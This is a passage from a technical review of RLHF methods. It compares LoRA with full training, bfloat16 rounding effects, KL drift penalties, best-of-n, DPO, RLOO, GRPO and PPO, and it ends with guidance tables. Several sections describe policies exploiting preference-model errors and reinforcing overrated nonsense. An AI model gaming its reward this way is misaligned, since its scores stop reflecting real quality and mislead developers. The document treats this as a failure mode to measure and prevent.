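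Unlike LoRA updates, which have low rank, the changes to the weight matrices in the models examined had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is consistent with the success of low-rank adapters, because rank counts every independent direction, however small the change in it. For example, adding a tiny number to each diagonal entry of a 4096 × 4096 matrix alters only 0.02% of the entries, but the change has full rank. Many different weight changes can also produce similar behaviour, so a low-rank update may have the same effect as a scattered one.

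Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than half that gap. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam typically moves a weight by about 10⁻⁶ or less per step. A weight that starts at one of the representable values would need around 60 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

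Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test adapted to this format and found that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate so that updates were large enough to survive rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared. Rounding explains only part of the sparsity, though, since supervised fine-tuning changed most weights in the same format. Five runs from the same starting model also changed many of the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model steers the larger updates towards particular regions and rounding hides the small updates elsewhere.

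Three papers from 2026 measure the rounding step by step. In *AuroraRL*, only 1.27% of the weights that had changed in 32-bit precision after one step still differed after conversion to bfloat16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* finds that 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights used for generating text changed at each step, and calculates that a steadily moving weight takes 50 to 200 steps to cross a rounding boundary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* explains that the 32-bit copy keeps accumulating these small updates until the rounded value changes, so they are usually delayed rather than lost. They are lost only if the program has no 32-bit copy.

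In PPO, the delay can make the policy that writes the responses lag behind the one the optimiser is adjusting, which adds to the mismatch between sampling and training software. An adapter kept separate from W should be less affected, because B starts at zero and bfloat16 represents small numbers much more finely. Merging the adapter into bfloat16 weights brings the rounding back, since a change of less than about 1/500 of a weight may be lost, so it is worth comparing the merged and unmerged policies on a few hundred prompts before release.

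### Whether partial training limits drift

When Sun and colleagues removed the drift penalty from their LoRA runs, the win rate rose from 47.5% to 48.2%. They suggest that LoRA itself restrains the policy, because it leaves most of the model unchanged. They note that testing this would require full training without the penalty, which they could not run.

The number of trained parameters cannot by itself limit the KL divergence. Suppose training adjusts a single parameter, added to the model's raw output for one token, and the initial model gives that token a probability of 0.001 at every position. If the parameter grows large enough, the policy produces only that token. Each token then adds ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, so a response of eighty tokens has a divergence of about 550 nats, more than twice what Stiennon's group reached by training all the parameters of a policy. Drift depends on the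 size of a change and its effect on the output, and LoRA does not limit the size of A and B.

Sun's own measurements agree with this. After 180 steps, policies trained without a penalty had drifted about six times as far as policies with the standard penalty, although both used the same small adapters. The policies without a penalty still won 47% to 49% of their comparisons. Across all the runs, win rates were highest between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, which is 10 to 24 nats for a response of 200 tokens, and fell at larger divergences. Some policies, which the researchers rewarded for drifting, passed 0.16 nats per token, where the preference score stopped rising in proportion to the square root of the divergence and in some cases began to fall. LoRA therefore left the policies enough freedom to over-optimise, even though removing the penalty alone did not clearly reduce quality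 in these runs.

Santacroce and colleagues found that, even with a penalty of β = 0.02, their ordinary LoRA policy learned to repeat its answers to the Stack Exchange questions. Several attempts to prevent this failed, and the policy's average win rate was lower than the SFT model's. Hydra with two adapters did not have this problem at the same rank and β. This may be because of Hydra's preference model, which the researchers consider more accurate.

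LoRA can still slow drift, since a policy with small adapters and a cautious learning rate may learn less in a given number of steps. Lin and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the loss of old abilities but also lowered the preference score, as expected if the policy had moved less. To show that LoRA restrains a policy in a more useful way, researchers would need to compare it with full training at equal drift, using the same preference model and an independent judge. None of the PPO experiments above did this.

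Sun and colleagues also suggest that dropping the penalty could save the memory taken up by the initial model. Switching the adapter off already saves that memory, so the penalty adds only one extra pass over each response. The extra pass is worthwhile because developers can set and measure how strongly the penalty limits drift.

### Choosing what to train

For a model of 7 billion parameters or more, LoRA is a sensible starting point. In a matched comparison using a preference model, Sidahmed and colleagues found no consistent loss of quality from LoRA at the larger size. Rank 16 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with separate adapters for the policy and the value model, adds little memory and avoids the placement that Thinking Machines found weakest. Full training is more attractive for small models, and for developers who have the hardware and can confirm that it improves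 results on their task. Freezing the lower layers makes sense when the software doesn't support adapters or when several networks need to share most of their computation.

LoRA and full training need different learning rates. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and perhaps fifteen times for runs of under about 100 steps. Huang's full PPO runs used 3 × 10⁻⁶, so 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ are reasonable rates to try with LoRA. However, the factor of ten comes from experiments without a preference model. Zhu and colleagues also report that raising the learning rate for low-rank adapters often destabilised training and led to early collapse.

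The scaling factor α has a similar effect. When B is zero, the first change to W′ is proportional to α times the learning rate, so reducing α from 64 to 1 makes that change 64 times smaller. Sun and colleagues lost about 6 points of win rate with α = 1 instead of 64. The adapter had the same capacity in both cases, so it probably learned too slowly with the smaller α. Developers who copy a learning rate from another project should also copy α and the rank.

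Dividing α by r makes it easier to tell whether a run is learning slowly because its adapter is too small or because its learning rate is badly chosen, since adapters of different ranks then learn at nearly the same speed at first. If a rank-16 and a rank-64 run are equally slow from the beginning, a higher rank is unlikely to help. If they match at first and the rank-16 run later falls behind, its adapter has probably run out of capacity.

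| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score and drift hardly move from the first batch | Learning rate or α too low | Triple the learning rate and keep the rank |
| Drift jumps, many tokens reach the clipping limit, and the score swings or collapses | Learning rate or α too high | Cut the learning rate to a third |
| The score keeps up with a higher-rank run, then falls behind | Adapter too small | Quadruple the rank |
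| Every rank falls short of full training by a similar amount | Adapters only on the attention layers, or a poor learning rate | Add adapters to the feed-forward layers, then search the learning rate again |
| The policy learns slowly and the value loss stays high | Value model's adapter too small or learning too slowly | Raise its rank or learning rate separately |
| LoRA falls behind full training only with large batches | A weakness of training B and A as a product, seen in supervised tests | Use smaller batches, since a higher rank did not help |

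A higher preference score at a higher rank can also mean that the larger adapter exploits more of the preference model's errors. Developers should therefore have an independent judge compare the lower-rank and higher-rank policies at similar drift before choosing the larger adapter.

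## Choosing between PPO and simpler methods

PPO keeps four networks in memory, trains two of them, and generates new text for every update. The main alternatives each leave out part of this. The memory figures below assume full training with 7 billion parameters per network, as in the earlier example.

| Method | What it removes | Networks it needs | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | All four | 252 |
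| RLOO or GRPO | The value model | Policy, initial model, preference model | 140 |
| DPO | Sampling, the preference model and the value model | Policy, initial model | 126 |
| Best-of-n | Training the policy | Initial model, preference model | 28 |

Removing the value model saves less memory when training uses LoRA. If the value model shares its frozen weights with the preference model, it needs only an adapter of less than 1 GB, so removing it mainly saves computation.

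### Best-of-n sampling

For each request, the initial model writes n responses, the preference model scores them, and the program returns the best:

ŷ = the response yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.9 for n = 128. Developers therefore know the drift in advance and don't have to tune the penalty coefficient β.

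Best-of-n can compete with PPO on quality. In the preference-model tests by Ivison and colleagues, best-of-16 raised the SFT model's average score by at least 5.8 points, and PPO against the same preference models raised it by 4.8 to 6.0. However, PPO's average covered more benchmarks.

Best-of-n uses more compute per request than a model trained with PPO. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request, so after about 67,000 requests it has generated as many extra responses as Huang's PPO runs did in total (one million). Even if PPO's updates brought training to five times the compute of its sampling alone, PPO would use less compute overall after about 330,000 requests. Best-of-n therefore suits low-volume services and trials of a new preference model.

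### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy directly on comparisons. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π\* = ρ · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a set of preference scores. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the preference model's loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Substituting the formula into that loss cancels Z:

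loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)])

DPO minimises this loss on stored comparisons, much like ordinary supervised training, but each comparison's loss includes the probabilities of only two responses. If both start at 0.02 and training lowers the preferred one to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The policy now writes the preferred response half as often, and the lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody compared.

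Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO's loss has solutions that PPO's objective rules out. In their example, the initial model writes two responses equally often and never writes a third, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time minimises DPO's loss. PPO's drift penalty excludes this policy because the initial model never writes the third response. A real language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty on such a policy would be large but finite.

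### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO and GRPO still sample from the policy and score the responses with a preference model. They replace the value model's prediction with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give the advantage in RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) for k responses as:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other responses' R) / (k − 1)

Here R is the combined reward, including the drift penalty. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipped loss and usually puts the penalty in the loss. Its original advantage, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, is:

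Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scores are instead 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99, RLOO's advantages shrink to a hundredth, but GRPO's stay the same because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A difference of 0.01 in a learned preference score is probably noise, so this division can produce large updates from meaningless differences. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO without the division.

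Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, apart from any token-level penalty. PPO's value model can in principle identify the token at which a response went wrong, but it is worth the extra memory and compute only if it does this well enough to improve the policy.

### DPO and PPO on the same comparisons

*DDO-RM* (2026) proposes another way of training against a preference model. It recommends comparing such methods with PPO using the same preference model, prompts and number of generated responses. DPO is a less direct comparison because it uses no separate preference model.

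Ivison and colleagues ran a nearly controlled comparison of DPO and PPO. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on five datasets, using the same comparisons for DPO and for PPO's preference model. PPO had the higher average on all five, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its largest gain over DPO was in coding (2.9 points), while it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Changing the data made a much bigger difference, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A developer with poor comparisons should therefore improve those before changing the algorithm.

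The same work also tested Llama 3 8B. Its text says DPO did better than PPO, but the results table shows the reverse, with PPO scoring 64.9 and DPO 64.1 when the preference model also had 8 billion parameters.

PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has compared responses. With a 70-billion-parameter preference model and prompts from the training set of GSM, a mathematics benchmark, PPO raised accuracy on GSM from 46% to 62%. Such gains depend on the preference model scoring responses to the new prompts accurately. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to their best Llama 3 run, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

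Xu and colleagues found larger differences. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's responses in 42% of comparisons and the DPO policy's in 30%, with the rest tied. They also trained Code Llama 34B on competitive programming. When each model made 1,000 attempts per problem and could submit 10 of them, the supervised model solved 15.2% of test problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none.

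DPO's score of zero is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use. The DPO model had started to write meaningless code, which suggests the run failed. It had also learned from programs in the dataset rather than its own attempts, while PPO received a reward from running test cases. Repeating DPO on the model's own programs raised the score to 3.2%, still well below the supervised model.

Unequal tuning may explain part of the gap. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the supervised model solved 38.6% and the first version of PPO only 18.0%, so a badly tuned run can be worse than no reinforcement learning. Normalising the advantages raised PPO to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving anchor to 44.4%. The reported DPO experiments varied the data and the starting model, not the optimiser's settings.

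Results on a safety dataset suggest that DPO falls behind PPO when the starting model's responses differ from those in the comparisons. Models trained from the same supervised model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time with PPO and 55.4% with DPO. Fine-tuning the supervised model on the dataset's safe responses first, which brought it closer to the comparisons, raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues then had the resulting model write new responses, labelled them with a preference model and ran DPO again. This raised the rate to 99.7%, but the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

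*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO is particularly prone to favouring long responses and overfitting to noisy labels, because it has no separately trained preference model to smooth them out.

### Whether the value model earns its place

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO addresses a problem language models rarely have, which is noisy updates. PPO's value model reduces this noise. That is essential when a policy starts from random parameters, but a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In their Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%.

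The comparison used Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference. RAFT fine-tunes the model on the best of several sampled responses, which in effect trains it to imitate best-of-n.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
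| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model, λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points with four responses per prompt. But the method in the fifth row uses a value model, as PPO does, and still beats PPO by up to 20 points, so having a value model can't explain all of PPO's deficit. The choice of λ may matter more, since PPO with λ below 1 also relies on the value model's later predictions. In separate tests, the preference score fell steadily as λ decreased, and removing clipping did no harm. Someone whose PPO run is underperforming can therefore try λ = 1 before switching algorithms.

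PPO may also have performed unusually badly here. Its Llama dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, and the judge had to choose the more helpful response. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Huang's group used a rate between them on the same summarisation task with a Pythia model of the same size, generated at least three times as many responses, and reached nearly 80%. The judges differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Huang's result makes it hard to conclude that RLOO produces better policies than well-tuned PPO. It is safer to conclude that RLOO reaches good results with less memory and tuning.

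### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether DPO's weakness comes from its loss or from training on old responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user prompts, and every method learned from the same preference model. For DPO, the preference model picked the best and worst of several sampled responses to form a pair. The researchers varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated responses. The table gives scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.

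| Method | Update of the generating model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | None | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Never | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Training DPO on fresh responses raised its AlpacaEval score by about 30 points, and updating the model that generated them every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating it every step. The ranking of DPO and GRPO is less certain, since GRPO came first on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. On Math500, offline DPO solved 53.7% of the math problems, while GRPO and the DPO versions with regular updates each solved between 57% and 59%.

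The experiment didn't include PPO, but it suggests that much of DPO's deficit in earlier comparisons came from training on text that didn't come from the current model. Regularly updated DPO needs sampling and a preference model, which ordinary DPO does not, but it still needs no value model.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a method that applies DPO's rearrangement at every token, in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. In this method, the expected reward after a token is expressed as β ln(π/ρ) plus the value before it, and this sum is fitted to the rewards that follow. With 1-billion-parameter policies, the two methods raised the combined reward about equally, but a language model acting as judge preferred the new method's responses. The PPO runs used a library's default settings, so tuning could again explain the difference.

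Most other recent comparisons use rewards that a program can check. Their results vary by task:

- *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports almost equal rewards after 250 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. PPO scored 0.567 and GRPO 0.575 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.
- *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared three algorithms on models that search for information to answer questions. GRPO often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE trained stably. REINFORCE was the most accurate overall. PPO beat GRPO on questions that needed one fact, and GRPO beat PPO on those that needed several.

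*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the clip that GRPO takes from PPO with a different way of limiting each update, and tested it with a learned preference model. The preference score rose faster and ended higher than with GRPO for both a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is evidence of faster optimisation, but not of better responses.

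### Why recipes for mathematics and code drop the drift penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training long mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty because the policy has to move far from the initial model anyway. The formula for the optimal policy shows why the penalty can get in the way. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the initial model answers correctly with probability p. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer are:

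p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p)

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves a problem 99.9% of the time if the initial model solves it 4% of the time. If the initial model solves it once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it only 2% of the time, because the penalty for the drift needed to solve it reliably would exceed the reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would solve both problems every time. The penalty therefore hardly affects easier problems but can prevent the policy from mastering the hardest ones.

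Removing the penalty has a drawback even here. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without it, a policy that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps every correct approach. In theory, even a very small β prevents this, because the optimal policy keeps correct answers in their initial proportions to one another.

In practice, a small penalty may not preserve this variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the usual reverse KL, or without any penalty, became less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts and forgot earlier abilities. Forward KL worked better. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, but a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.

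The argument for dropping the penalty assumes that the reward is accurate on unusual text. If a program correctly verifies an answer that the initial model would write once in a million attempts, the policy should learn to write it. But a preference model is least reliable on such text, and without a penalty, training reinforces rare nonsense that the model overrates as much as it reinforces a rare correct solution. The collapse of the earlier mathematics runs with a language model as judge is an example of this problem.

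*DAPO* avoids reward models because policies exploit them, and describes keeping the policy near the initial model as part of RLHF's aim. Ahmadian and colleagues remove most parts of PPO but keep the penalty on drift, which they call crucial because text becomes less coherent without it.

### What developers use

Published recipes have moved from PPO to several other algorithms. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and TÜLU 2 among the open models trained with DPO. By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods and attributed GRPO's spread to its success in training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Lambert also describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning and notes that developers can tune many of these algorithms for a given task.

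Many new recipes use rewards that a program can check, and the simpler methods also need less memory and are easier to use. The shift away from PPO therefore doesn't show that it does worse in a fair comparison on preference scores.

Evidence about closed models is much weaker. In 2024, Xu and colleagues named ChatGPT and Claude as successes of PPO, but for Claude they cited only the web address of the chat service. Closed labs generally don't publish the algorithm behind a current model, so outsiders can't tell whether these labs still use PPO or have found its value model worth the extra memory and computation.

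### Matching the method to the project

For a new project with a learned preference score, best-of-n is a good first test because it shows whether the preference model picks better responses before anyone trains a policy. If it does, RLOO is a sensible default for training. PPO is worth the added complexity when it outperforms simpler methods on the intended task in a comparison with equal sampling and similar tuning effort.

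| Condition | Method it favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few user requests, or a preference model that still needs testing | Best-of-n | Every request costs n times as much to generate |
| Clean comparisons of text similar to the initial model's own, and little computing power | DPO on stored comparisons | Long responses, noisy labels and drift towards responses nobody compared |
| A good preference model, and a system that can generate new responses every few steps | DPO with regular updates | Pairs of best and worst responses make the preference model's errors more influential |
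| A good preference model, but too little memory or time to train a value model | RLOO with the drift penalty | Several responses per prompt, with no separate credit for each token |
| Answers that a program can check, with several attempts per problem | GRPO, with a small penalty or none | Collapse and loss of variety |
| Enough memory for a value model, experience in tuning PPO, and a measured gain on the task | PPO with the drift penalty | An untuned run can end up worse than the supervised model |
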